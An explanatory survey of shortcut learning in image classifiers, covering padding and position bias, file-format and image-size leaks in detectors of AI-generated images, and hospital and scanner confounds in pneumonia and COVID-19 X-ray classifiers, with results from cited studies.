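With ordinary zero padding, the network mostly classified by height and did not use the order of the colours. The last method made position useless, but the test may overstate how well it works, because the background was black and the added zeros may have blended into it. In most photographs, the picture's edge would stand out.

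The first row seems to contradict *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), which reports that networks without padding cannot encode position. The experiments probably measure different things. Without padding, a unit inside the network receives no signal about its position. But the filter can't be centred on pixels at the edge, so a pattern there produces fewer responses than the same pattern in the middle, and a classifier that pools all the responses can use the difference.

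Information about position reaches far into the image from its edges. Kayhan and van Gemert found that a ResNet-18 could distinguish a top-left from a bottom-right position even with 128 pixels of black border on every side. Every point in a 224 by 224 pixel input is closer to an edge than that, at most 112 pixels away.

Padding seems to have little effect on which class ordinary ImageNet classifiers predict. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) identified 81 filters in a ResNet-50, about 2% of those they examined, that respond distinctively to the padded edge. When they replaced the zero padding with reflected values for these filters alone, the total probability assigned to "drum" fell by 9% and that assigned to "cheetah" rose by 10%. Making the same change to 81 randomly chosen filters had little effect on most classes. However, among the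 5,000 photographs whose outputs changed most, the predicted class changed in only 67.

### Centred skin lesions

Position matters more when the object appears in the same part of every picture. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) studied networks that outline skin lesions by labelling each pixel as lesion or background. Lesions in the ISIC 2017 data set tend to be near the centre, so pixels whose surroundings include zero padding are almost always background. A network can label those pixels correctly without using the skin's appearance.

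To test this, the researchers cut each photograph into quarters and kept one at random, so a lesion from the middle ended up in a corner of that quarter. They trained one network on whole photographs and another on quarters. To compare them, they divided the pictures into bands at increasing distance from the centre and calculated the Dice score in each band. The Dice score is twice the area that the predicted and true lesions share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

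The network trained on whole photographs scored lower towards the edge, where it often labelled lesions as background. The network trained on quarters performed about equally well at all distances, so random cropping during training removed the dependence on position. Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 15% of papers on skin lesion segmentation since 2014 had used random cropping. They expect that reflecting or repeating edge pixels would help less, since those patterns are also recognisable.

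The experiment shows that centred training data cause the failure, but it doesn't isolate the role of zero padding, because both networks used it. Unlike the whole photographs, many of the quarters also contain only part of a lesion, and resizing them to 256 by 256 pixels makes the lesion appear twice as large. Training a network without zero padding on the same centred photographs would test the role of padding more directly.

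Lin and colleagues left open whether vision transformers have the same weakness. A vision transformer divides the picture into patches and needs no zero padding, but it usually receives a code for each patch's position and could learn from these codes that lesions are in the middle.

Later work makes that likely. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, found that position codes contributed a lot to predictions on photographs of house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit, and little on satellite images, where an object's location doesn't matter. On the satellite images, the classifier was more accurate without them.

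*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, on microscope images of materials that look much the same throughout. A linear model could predict a patch's position from DINOv2's features with an R² of at least 0.8, where 1 would be perfect. The paper found similar biases in other transformers trained without labels, but much weaker ones in those trained with labels or captions. When someone marks a few areas of such an image and a simple classifier extends the labels to the rest, the classifier may therefore learn the position of the marks instead of the appearance of the material. Neither study repeated the experiment with skin lesions.

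### Object size and position differ between classes

In skin lesion data, centring separates lesion pixels from background pixels. When each label covers a whole image, the object's size and position can differ between classes. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured both for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects. On average, the objects fill about half the picture. Toyshops are the largest and most centred, volleyballs are the least centred, and balance beams are the smallest.

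A central crop therefore affects classes differently. It can cut the ball out of a photograph labelled "volleyball", leaving only the surroundings as evidence for the label, while a toyshop that fills the frame remains recognisable. Fatima and colleagues painted over the objects and found that volleyball was among the classes that a classifier still recognised well. Across all classes, smaller and less centred objects correlated weakly with greater reliance on the background.

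They also pasted objects at different sizes into the centre or top right corner of a 224 by 224 picture, on either the original background or one from another photograph. A ResNet-50 that was right on 80.2% of ordinary test photographs achieved the following accuracy:

| Size of pasted object | Centre, own background | Corner, own background | Centre, other background | Corner, other background |
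|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 pixels | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| 84 × 84 pixels | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
| 56 × 56 pixels | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Size had a much larger effect than position. Some of the loss may come from the pasting, which left rectangular seams and squeezed elongated objects into squares. But further training on equal numbers of all the combinations raised the lowest figure from 6.8% to 54.5%, which shows that the small objects were still recognisable.

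### Cropping one class around the object

The differences become much larger when a script crops the classes by different rules. Suppose a developer wants to find birds' nests in drone photographs, and annotators have drawn a box around each nest. For the positive class, the script cuts out each box with a margin of 10% on every side. For the negative class, it cuts random squares of 448 by 448 pixels from photographs without nests. It then resizes every crop to 224 by 224 pixels.

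A nest with a box 160 pixels wide gives a crop 192 pixels wide. The script enlarges this crop but shrinks every negative to half its width. The positive therefore has the repeating noise pattern of an enlarged picture and no detail above 0.429 cycles per pixel. The nest is always in the middle, about 187 pixels wide, with a margin of about 19 pixels on either side. The negatives are random squares with no such regular layout.

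If a box isn't square, resizing its crop to a square also distorts the nest. If a nest's 192-pixel crop extends 12 pixels beyond the side of the photograph, the script fills the gap with black, which leaves 14 black columns after resizing. The random squares always fit inside the photograph, so they never contain black columns. Colour fringes from the lens could also differ if nests tend to be nearer the centre of the photographs than the random squares are.

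A classifier could separate these two classes without learning what a nest looks like. In use, the software might divide each new photograph into 448-pixel-wide squares and classify each one. The same nest would be 80 pixels wide and could be anywhere in the square, so a classifier that relied on enlargement or centring would miss it. Framing also affects chest X-ray classifiers.

The developer could instead crop the negatives around other objects, such as clumps of leaves, using boxes of the same sizes, shapes and positions. Crop size, centring, stretching and black columns would then no longer predict the class. But the classifier would still train on nests 187 pixels wide and then have to find nests 80 pixels wide, so the developer would also need to crop the training pictures at the scale used in practice.

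## Do detectors of AI-generated images recognise the generator or the file format?

A detector of AI-generated images classifies pictures as real (taken with a camera) or fake (made by an image generator). Modern fakes often contain no visible mistakes, so most detectors look for faint traces in the pixels, such as the periodic patterns left by a generator's repeated enlarging. Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) point out in *BIAS-ID* that this makes the task unusually sensitive to processing. A program that recognises barns should give the same answer after mild compression because the barn is still visible, but a detector of fakes has to respond to fine details that compression and resizing change.

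### How the file format came to match the label

The real and generated images in a data set usually differ in file format and image size. The real photographs come from older collections such as ImageNet, whose makers gathered JPEG files of many sizes from the web. A generator produces images of a fixed size, which researchers tend to save as lossless PNG files.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, compared six data sets for training detectors. The generated images in all six were PNG files in a few fixed sizes, while the real photographs in five were JPEGs. In the sixth, most of the photographs had been JPEGs before being saved as PNG, which keeps the traces of the earlier compression. The makers of two data sets had resized the photographs to 256 by 256 pixels to match the fakes. The fakes were generated at that size, so only the photographs carried traces of resizing.

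The best known of the six is GenImage, which pairs the photographs of ImageNet-1k with about as many pictures from eight generators. Seven of these are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. The eighth, BigGAN, is a generative adversarial network, an older type that learns by trying to fool a second network. Most of the photographs have a JPEG quality factor of 96, and none of the fakes has undergone compression. The sizes differ too, so each group changes by a different amount when a script resizes it to 224 pixels for the network:

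| Source | Typical size in pixels | Width after resizing |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 × 128 | 175% |
| ADM, GLIDE, VQDM | 256 × 256 | 88% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong | 512 × 512 | 44% |
| Midjourney | 1,024 × 1,024 | 22% |
| Real photographs | around 450 × 450 | around 50% |

In the standard GenImage test, researchers train a detector on one generator's fakes and test it on the fakes of all eight generators. Grommelt and colleagues repeated this with ResNet-50 and got the same results as GenImage's makers. Each detector was almost perfect on the generator it had trained on and poor on most others. When they sorted the generators by image size, they found that detectors transferred best between generators whose images were similar in size.

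### Compressed fakes pass as real

To find out whether the detectors relied on the file format, Grommelt and colleagues compressed the test images. At a quality factor of 95, where people would hardly notice the compression, accuracy averaged over all pairs of training and test generators was only 53.9%. At quality 80 it was 50.6%, about what a program would get by calling every picture real. As compression increased, the detectors labelled more fakes as real, but they still rarely labelled a photograph as fake.

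The detectors may have learned that JPEG traces indicate a real photograph. Alternatively, compression may have erased the generator's traces, which would be ordinary fragility rather than a leak.

To separate the two, the researchers used real photographs without compression. They took portraits at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels from FFHQ, a collection of faces stored as PNG files, and gave them to the detector trained on Midjourney's fakes. Then they compressed the same portraits at lower and lower quality:

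| | PNG | JPEG 95 | JPEG 90 | JPEG 80 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly called real | 80.45% | 94.84% | 98.93% | 99.95% | 99.99% | 100% |

Compressing the pictures made the detector more accurate, whereas a fragile detector would have become less accurate. Photographs contain no generator traces, so compression can't have improved these results by destroying such traces. The content and size of the portraits stayed the same, so they can't explain the rise either.

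Compression also smooths fine texture, so the detector might have learned to treat the texture of uncompressed skin and hair as a generator's trace. It would then be responding to missing detail rather than to JPEG artefacts, but the data set would still be the cause. When Ricker and colleagues trained a small detector on the reverse pairing, uncompressed photographs and compressed fakes, compression pushed its scores towards "fake" instead.

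DIRE detects fakes by comparing a picture with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it. Its makers trained it on JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. In *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2024) tested it on fakes paired with photographs from several collections. On DALL·E 2's fakes, DIRE had an AUROC of 0.999 when the real pictures were JPEG photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, but 0.447, slightly worse than guessing, when they were uncompressed photographs from RAISE. Its average across all generators was 0.997 with COCO and 0.455 with RAISE.

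File format probably explains much of this gap but not all of it. LSUN's photographs of rooms and other scenes are also JPEGs, but DIRE scored only 0.534 with them. Cozzolino and colleagues' own detector, which learns only from real photographs, scored 0.922 with COCO and 0.893 with RAISE.

*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes a newer detector that was also first trained on DIRE's pairing of JPEG photographs and PNG fakes. To check for a leak, the researchers retrained it with PNG files in both classes. The retrained version performed consistently well on PNG files and on copies compressed at quality 95 and 75. This is good evidence that the method can work without the format difference, but it doesn't show that the original version ignored that difference.

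### PNG files that had been JPEGs

Researchers who want to rule out the format leak need a test set in which neither class has been compressed. Many have used Synthbuster, created by Bammey (2023), which contains 1,000 images from each of nine generators. Bammey based the prompts on the photographs in RAISE and recommends using those photographs as the real class. He states that none of the images in Synthbuster underwent JPEG compression or resampling.

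Ricker and colleagues left out the images from Adobe Firefly, one of the nine generators, because, according to a report on the project's code page, these PNG files were really JPEGs. A script that checks file extensions would miss this, although the pixels still contain traces of JPEG compression.

Other researchers had already relied on the data set's description. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) argues that good performance on Synthbuster can't come from JPEG traces, because neither class contains them. Cozzolino and colleagues made the same argument for their own detector. Their argument still holds, because the report concerned only Firefly and their experiment used fakes from DALL·E 2, GLIDE, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL.

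The main comparison included Firefly, whose mislabelled files reverse the usual leak, since the fakes have JPEG traces and the photographs don't. A detector that treats JPEG traces as a sign of a real photograph should therefore do worse than chance on Firefly, and several detectors did. One that looks for differences in noise had an AUROC of 0.118 on Firefly, although it averaged 0.939 on the test sets with COCO photographs. But it also scored 0.002 on DALL·E 3, whose files no one had reported as mislabelled, so its failure on Firefly may have another cause.

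### Mistakes at the fakes' own size

GenImage's fixed image sizes could leak the label even if every file had the same format. Resizing to 224 pixels enlarges only one large group, BigGAN's 128-pixel images. Bilinear resizing gives them the seven-pixel noise pattern described earlier, while a typical photograph shrinks by half and doesn't get the pattern.

To test whether detectors rely on image size, Grommelt and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs by width and height and measured how often detectors correctly classified them as real. They first retrained the detectors on images that all had a JPEG quality factor of 96, because the original detectors' results would have hidden any effect of size. Those detectors identified photographs almost perfectly at every size, apparently from their JPEG traces.

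The retrained detectors made most of their mistakes on photographs that were about as large as the fakes they had trained on. The BigGAN detector classified most photographs correctly except very small ones, with one side between 100 and 150 pixels. The detector for ADM, whose fakes measure 256 by 256 pixels, did worse on photographs of that size and slightly larger. The Midjourney detector did worse on large photographs. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, probably because its fakes are about as large as most ImageNet photographs, so size was a poor guide to the label.

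The photograph size that was difficult to classify changed with the generator. If small photographs were harder to classify for other reasons, such as poor quality, they should have been harder for every detector. Some size groups contained very few photographs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single figure.

### Retraining on matched data

The researchers then removed both differences from the training set. They kept only photographs with a quality factor of 96 and compressed the fakes to the same quality. They also used only fakes from the three generators with 512-pixel output and photographs measuring 450 to 550 pixels on each side. Each ImageNet class had equal numbers of real and fake images. These restrictions reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

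The new detectors had less than a quarter of the training data, but their average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators was higher. It rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a vision transformer.

Detectors trained on GenImage did not do well on every generator, although all eight parts of the dataset pair JPEG photographs with PNG fakes and a detector that relied on the format should have. Grommelt and colleagues suggest two explanations. With the format difference removed, the network may have had to find generator traces, which carry over better to other generators. Alternatively, the original detectors may never have learned a simple distinction between compressed and uncompressed pictures. Diffusion models trained on JPEG photographs imitate compression traces in their output, so a detector might learn to tell genuine traces from one generator's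 imitations, and another generator's imitations may look different.

A change in the test may also explain part of the improvement. For the new detectors, the researchers compressed PNG test images at quality 96 and resized every picture to 512 pixels before cropping it. The resizing brought BigGAN fakes closer to the size of the training images. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the matched procedure as a whole, not of the training data alone.

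Another result is easier to interpret. The researchers had also trained detectors with matched compression but without restricting image size, and they tested these on the same heavily compressed pictures as the original detectors:

| Quality of test images | Trained on original files | Trained at quality 96 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 53.91% | 67.17% |
| 80 | 50.62% | 59.37% |
| 60 | 50.58% | 55.07% |

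At quality 95, the second group was more than 13 percentage points better on average, so the compressed images still contained evidence that the original detectors had failed to use. At quality 60, the advantage was much smaller, which suggests that heavy compression does destroy many of the generators' traces.

After the researchers matched both image size and format, accuracy fell in one case. Detectors trained on Stable Diffusion had recognised Wukong's fakes extremely well, but their accuracy on these images dropped by about 7 points. Both generators produce 512-pixel images, so the detectors had probably relied partly on size before the matching. The smaller training set may also account for part of the drop.

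Real and generated images can still differ in other ways after their format and size are matched. Stable Diffusion was trained on web pictures from LAION, which differ in style from the ImageNet photographs in the real class, and a detector could learn that difference. Grommelt and colleagues add that some generators put an invisible watermark in their output, which would also be easy to detect but wouldn't help identify images from generators that don't use one.

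### Detectors that had no chance to learn the leak

The experiments so far tested detectors trained on labelled examples. Some newer ones need no such training. They use an existing network to score each picture and classify it as fake if the score passes a threshold. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (June 2026), Zhou and Wang tested two such scores on 800 real and 700 generated pictures from GenImage.

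The first score measures how well Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reproduces a picture. The autoencoder turns a picture into a small set of numbers and rebuilds it from them, which tends to change generated pictures less than real ones. Zhou and Wang measured the changes with either AlexNet or VGG-16, two standard networks. The second score measures how much added noise changes the picture's DINOv2 features, on the assumption that the features of real photographs change less.

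To remove the difference in format, the researchers saved every picture again as a JPEG at quality 95. They also tested how well each score withstood further compression to quality 50, with and without this step:

| Score (AUROC) | Original files | All saved at quality 95 | Original files, then quality 50 | Saved at 95, then quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, AlexNet | 0.740 | 0.749 | 0.762 | 0.760 |
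| Reconstruction, VGG-16 | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| Stability under noise | 0.692 | 0.682 | 0.677 | 0.675 |

Saving all pictures in the same format changed the results by 0.01 or less, but it had more effect on the conclusions about robustness. With the original files, heavy compression seemed to improve the AlexNet version by 0.022, which makes little sense for a detector that depends on fine detail. With all pictures in the same format, the apparent improvement was half as large, and almost all of it came from BigGAN. This correction is imperfect because the photographs were compressed twice and the fakes once, but a large format effect would probably still have been visible.

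Resizing had a far greater effect. In one version of the test, Zhou and Wang resized each picture to 512 pixels on its shorter side. In the other, they kept its original resolution and cropped it if necessary. Without resizing, the AUROC with VGG-16 fell from 0.911 to 0.528 for BigGAN's fakes and rose from 0.834 to 0.989 for Midjourney's.

Image size is a plausible explanation. Enlarging a BigGAN picture from 128 to 512 pixels makes it very smooth, and smooth pictures should be easy for an autoencoder to reproduce. The picture is then scored as fake, but an enlarged thumbnail of a real photograph might be too. A Midjourney picture is shrunk by half, which packs its detail more densely and makes it harder to reproduce. Zhou and Wang didn't test small photographs separately, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, preprocessing can turn image size into evidence for the label even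 without training the detector on labelled data.

The share of a GenImage score that comes from leakage therefore varies between detectors. A detector trained on the original files can depend heavily on the format, because its training rewarded it for doing so. The training-free scores had no labels from which to learn that JPEG means "real", and their performance depends little on the format, though it may depend a good deal on image size. A near-perfect result on the generator used for training is the hardest to interpret, because any one of the format, the image size and the generator's traces would be enough to produce it.

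The June audit used only 100 fakes per generator and photographs from a single source. Its 0.38 difference is too large to be sampling error, but smaller differences between generators may not replicate.

### Turning the picture on its side

Even a detector that recognises the generator may do so only under narrow conditions. In *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?*, Lorch and Böhme (2024) studied the effects of rotating a picture by 90 degrees.

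The researchers designed their training data to exclude the leaks described above. They made a fake of each real photograph by passing it through an image generator's autoencoder. The fake showed the same scene and differed only in the traces the autoencoder added. They also rotated the photographs at random beforehand, so that a detector couldn't rely on a typical horizon or row of buildings.

A detector trained on fakes from the Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder classified nearly every test picture correctly. When Lorch and Böhme rotated the test pictures by 90 degrees, its accuracy fell to 67%. It still recognised real photographs but detected only 34.9% of the fakes. For the DALL·E Mini autoencoder, the same rotation reduced the share of fakes detected only slightly, from 99.9% to 97.9%.

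The difference appears in the average noise of the images. The Stable Diffusion XL autoencoder leaves a fine pattern along the vertical axis but not the horizontal one, and the detector had evidently learned to detect it in only that direction. The pattern is a real trace of the generator, but someone could evade the detector by generating a scene on its side and then rotating the image upright.

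Ricker and colleagues tested six published detectors on rotated pictures and found that the scores of real photographs shifted slightly more than those of fakes. A missing generator trace can't explain that difference, so it may not be the only cause.

Ordinary photographs also carry traces of their orientation, because JPEG often compresses horizontal and vertical detail differently. In the most widely used JPEG table, the step for a pattern with one cycle per block is 10 if the brightness varies horizontally and 14 if it varies vertically. Many cameras also store colour at half resolution horizontally but at full resolution vertically. Lorch and Böhme found this setting in 26 of 27 cameras in one forensic collection. When they rotated test photographs by 90 degrees, the accuracy of a network trained to identify the camera model fell from 94% to 85%.

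These traces could leak the label if rotation differs between classes. Suppose all files are JPEGs, and a script turns portrait photographs upright while the generated pictures never need turning. The compression traces would then be rotated in some of the real photographs but in none of the generated pictures, even if both classes had the same format, quality factor and size.

### What current detectors do

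Some datasets still leak the class through the file format, despite earlier warnings. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (September 2026) tests detectors on real faces from FFHQ and faces generated by StyleGAN, all stored as JPEGs. Among the files checked, all the real ones had one table of JPEG step sizes and all the generated ones had another, so a program could separate the classes without decoding the images. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.9961 on this collection, but according to the paper, it is unclear how much of that is due to compression.

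The formats can also be reversed. The real photographs collected for *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) arrived as WebP files, a newer compressed format, while the generated images were JPEGs. For a detector that had learned "JPEG means real" from GenImage, the format would be a misleading cue here, and a detector trained on these files could learn the opposite rule.

Some recent data sets are designed to avoid the problem. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) converts all images to JPEG with the same settings. *AIGI-26* (2026), a benchmark from November, also balances image sizes and removes the metadata.

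*REALIS*, a benchmark from September 2026, tests existing detectors on newer and better matched pictures. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) collected 1.43 million pictures, with fakes from 42 generators. They wrote the prompts from descriptions of real photographs and applied the same limits on size, brightness and quality to real and generated pictures. For the hardest part, called Expert, they selected real and generated pictures that were especially similar in content and visual quality. They also made a processed version of each test set by applying one to five changes, such as blur, cropping or repeated compression, to every picture.

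The following AUROCs are for four published detectors. The last column shows the results after Gushchin and colleagues had trained them further on REALIS:

| Detector | GenImage | Expert | Expert, processed | Expert, processed, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.973 | 0.547 | 0.443 | 0.634 |
| SAFE | 0.891 | 0.469 | 0.489 | 0.555 |
| SPAI | 0.854 | 0.737 | 0.541 | 0.594 |
| UFD | 0.801 | 0.440 | 0.422 | 0.752 |

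RINE's fall from 0.973 to 0.547 happened before any processing. It should not all be attributed to leakage in GenImage, because REALIS also has newer generators, different photographs and more closely matched content. RINE may not detect the traces of generators that appeared after its training. The comparison does show that a high score on GenImage is a poor guide to a detector's performance on current fakes.

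Further training greatly improved results on unprocessed pictures, where RINE reached 0.851 on Expert, but processing removed much of that gain. Repeated compression and JPEG damage in particular made conventional detectors miss more fakes. Either the old format leak or the destruction of the generators' traces by compression could explain this, and Gushchin and colleagues didn't run a control like the one with the FFHQ portraits. They also caution that matching content and quality doesn't exclude other shortcuts in the pixels.

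A more direct test varies the format of each class separately. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (November 2026) combines four versions of the real pictures with four versions of the fakes: unprocessed, JPEG at quality 75, WebP at quality 80, and re-posted three times. Its detector starts from a score based on language descriptions. WebP compression raised this score towards "fake" by about one standard deviation for real photographs, but hardly changed it for generated pictures.

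The researchers then used real photographs to estimate such shifts and subtracted them from all scores. This reduced the shift for real photographs under WebP to at most a fifth of a standard deviation. But the fakes' scores had barely shifted, so the same correction lowered them by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations and made compressed fakes look more real. The remaining effect on accuracy was modest. With real photographs at JPEG quality 75, the average AUROC for one version of the detector was 0.986 when the fakes were unprocessed and 0.946 when they had been re-posted three times.

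## What have medical image classifiers learned from scanners, hospitals and file conversion?

In the data sets for detecting AI-generated images, file format matched the label because the real and generated pictures came from different sources. Medical data sets often have the same problem, because sick and healthy people tend to be scanned in different places. Hospital wards treat many patients with pneumonia and X-ray them in bed with portable machines, while outpatient clinics see healthier people and use fixed machines. For a rare or new disease, researchers may have to collect cases from several hospitals or journal articles and take healthy controls from an older archive.

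The sources also differ in how they convert recordings into ordinary image files. Hospitals store X-rays in the DICOM format, which can hold thousands of grey levels, while the PNG and JPEG files used to train networks usually hold 256. The conversion spreads a chosen range of recorded values, called a window, over those 256 levels. A recorded value of 1,500 becomes grey level 64 with a window from 1,000 to 3,000, but 85 with a window from 500 to 3,500. If the hospital with most of the pneumonia cases uses the first window and the others use the second, the same healthy tissue will usually be darker in the pneumonia class.

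### Pneumonia and the hospital

The pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals, mentioned in the first section, comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

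When the NIH and Mount Sinai images are combined, about 91% of the pneumonia cases come from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the other images do. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using the pictures, therefore gave Zech and colleagues a high AUROC of 0.861 on their test images.

They then trained a DenseNet-121, a widely used network, on images from one or both hospitals. The table shows its AUROC on new images:

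| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test set but 0.805 and 0.733 on the two hospitals separately. The combined set contains many pairs of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network can rank these pairs correctly by giving all Mount Sinai images higher scores, but this doesn't help it rank patients from the same hospital.

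This gap alone doesn't prove that the network learned a shortcut. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images also did better on the combined set, even though it couldn't have learned differences between hospitals from its training data. Training on both hospitals didn't make the network worse in Indiana, although the Indiana results are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia cases. The combined test set mainly overstated how well the network would work elsewhere.

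A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the network used the hospital. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
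| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on the hospitals it had trained on as their pneumonia rates became more unequal, but it did worse in Indiana than when the rates were equal. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so it can't be explained by Mount Sinai's patients looking sicker.

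It is less clear how the network recognised the hospital. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It often used the metal tokens that staff place in the picture to mark left and right, but it didn't need them. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suggest that differences in how the images were acquired, processed or compressed could explain this, but they didn't test these separately.

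The patients also differed in age, averaging 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of people too unstable to go to the radiology department. The software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports also counted pneumonia more liberally, including cases where the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility. These differences help explain the unequal pneumonia rates, and some may also have helped the network recognise the hospital.

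Images from a single hospital can carry traces of the department that took them. A network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted greys, so that air was white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

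In this case the trace was easy to detect but not very useful for predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia was somewhat more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), but only 7% of the images came from the emergency department, so knowing the department alone would give an AUROC of about 0.51. The researchers didn't test whether their pneumonia classifier used the trace.

### COVID-19 cases from journal articles

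Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported that their networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical data set from this work. The 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection, and most had been cropped from figures in scientific publications. The 112,120 negative X-rays were older and came from the NIH. An image's source therefore completely determined its label (Cramér's V = 1).

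They also assembled a second data set, in which the 1,596 positive X-rays came from several hospitals and the 96,270 negatives from only one. The two collections also covered different periods. The data set had seemed safer because both collections came from the Valencia region of Spain and the same research team had published them.

Networks trained on either data set did well on new images from that data set but poorly on images from the other. The network trained on the first data set lost half its predictive performance on the Spanish images.

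DeGrave and colleagues considered several other explanations for this loss. Simpler networks had the same problem, so an overly complex model wasn't the cause. Another possibility was that patients in journal articles had more visible disease than the Spanish patients, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

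To see how the classes differed, the researchers trained an image generator to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generator changed the brightness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease. It also changed the left and right markers and the brightness of the image borders. The border differences could come from the patient's position, the direction of the X-ray beam or image processing.

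The generator's changes show what differed between the classes in the data, not what a classifier used. Heatmaps for the classifiers highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues then tested some of these features directly by editing images:

- When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one.
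- In a negative X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images. The odds rose about 700-fold.

At most 4 of 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The networks therefore responded to the markers and to the framing of the body, but the quoted changes are for individual images, so they don't show how large the effect usually is.

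In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (2021), Nauta, Walsh and colleagues tested a skin lesion classifier with photographs from the ISIC archive, where 46% of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones had a coloured calibration patch beside them. Classifying the lesions only by whether a patch was present would give an AUROC of about 0.73. When the researchers inserted patches into 361 photographs of malignant lesions, the classifier misclassified significantly more of those lesions as benign.

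In the COVID-19 study, even the performance that remained at new hospitals may have come partly from shortcuts. Networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both data sets, and either could be correlated with COVID-19 in both. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease, but they could not measure that share directly.

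### Contrast and sharpness

A developer can cut out or cover a marker, but not contrast or sharpness, which affect the whole picture, including the lungs. Both depend on the X-ray machine, its settings and the manufacturer's processing software. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) tested whether these properties alone could separate COVID-19 cases from other X-rays.

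Researchers took 46,894 X-rays without abnormal findings, randomly split them in half and changed the contrast of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only about contrast, since neither half contained disease. They trained another network on sharpness in the same way.

Real lung disease could also change contrast or sharpness, so the researchers first tried both networks on X-rays from the Henry Ford hospitals in the United States, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months. Neither network separated the classes well, with AUROCs of 0.48 for contrast and 0.56 for sharpness. When the researchers added an artificial difference to one class, both networks detected it perfectly.

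They then used the two networks on other COVID-19 data sets:

| Data set | AUROC from sharpness | AUROC from contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV, Spain | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, United States | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Computer scientists released COVIDx, a public data set, while medical professionals curated the other three. DeGrave and colleagues also took their Spanish positives from BIMCV, but paired them with negatives from an older archive. Here both classes came from BIMCV, and the contrast and sharpness differences were small.

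Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe the three medical data sets as free of these shortcuts, because some values, such as 0.56 for BIMCV and 0.45 for MIDRC, differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The differences are still much smaller than in COVIDx.

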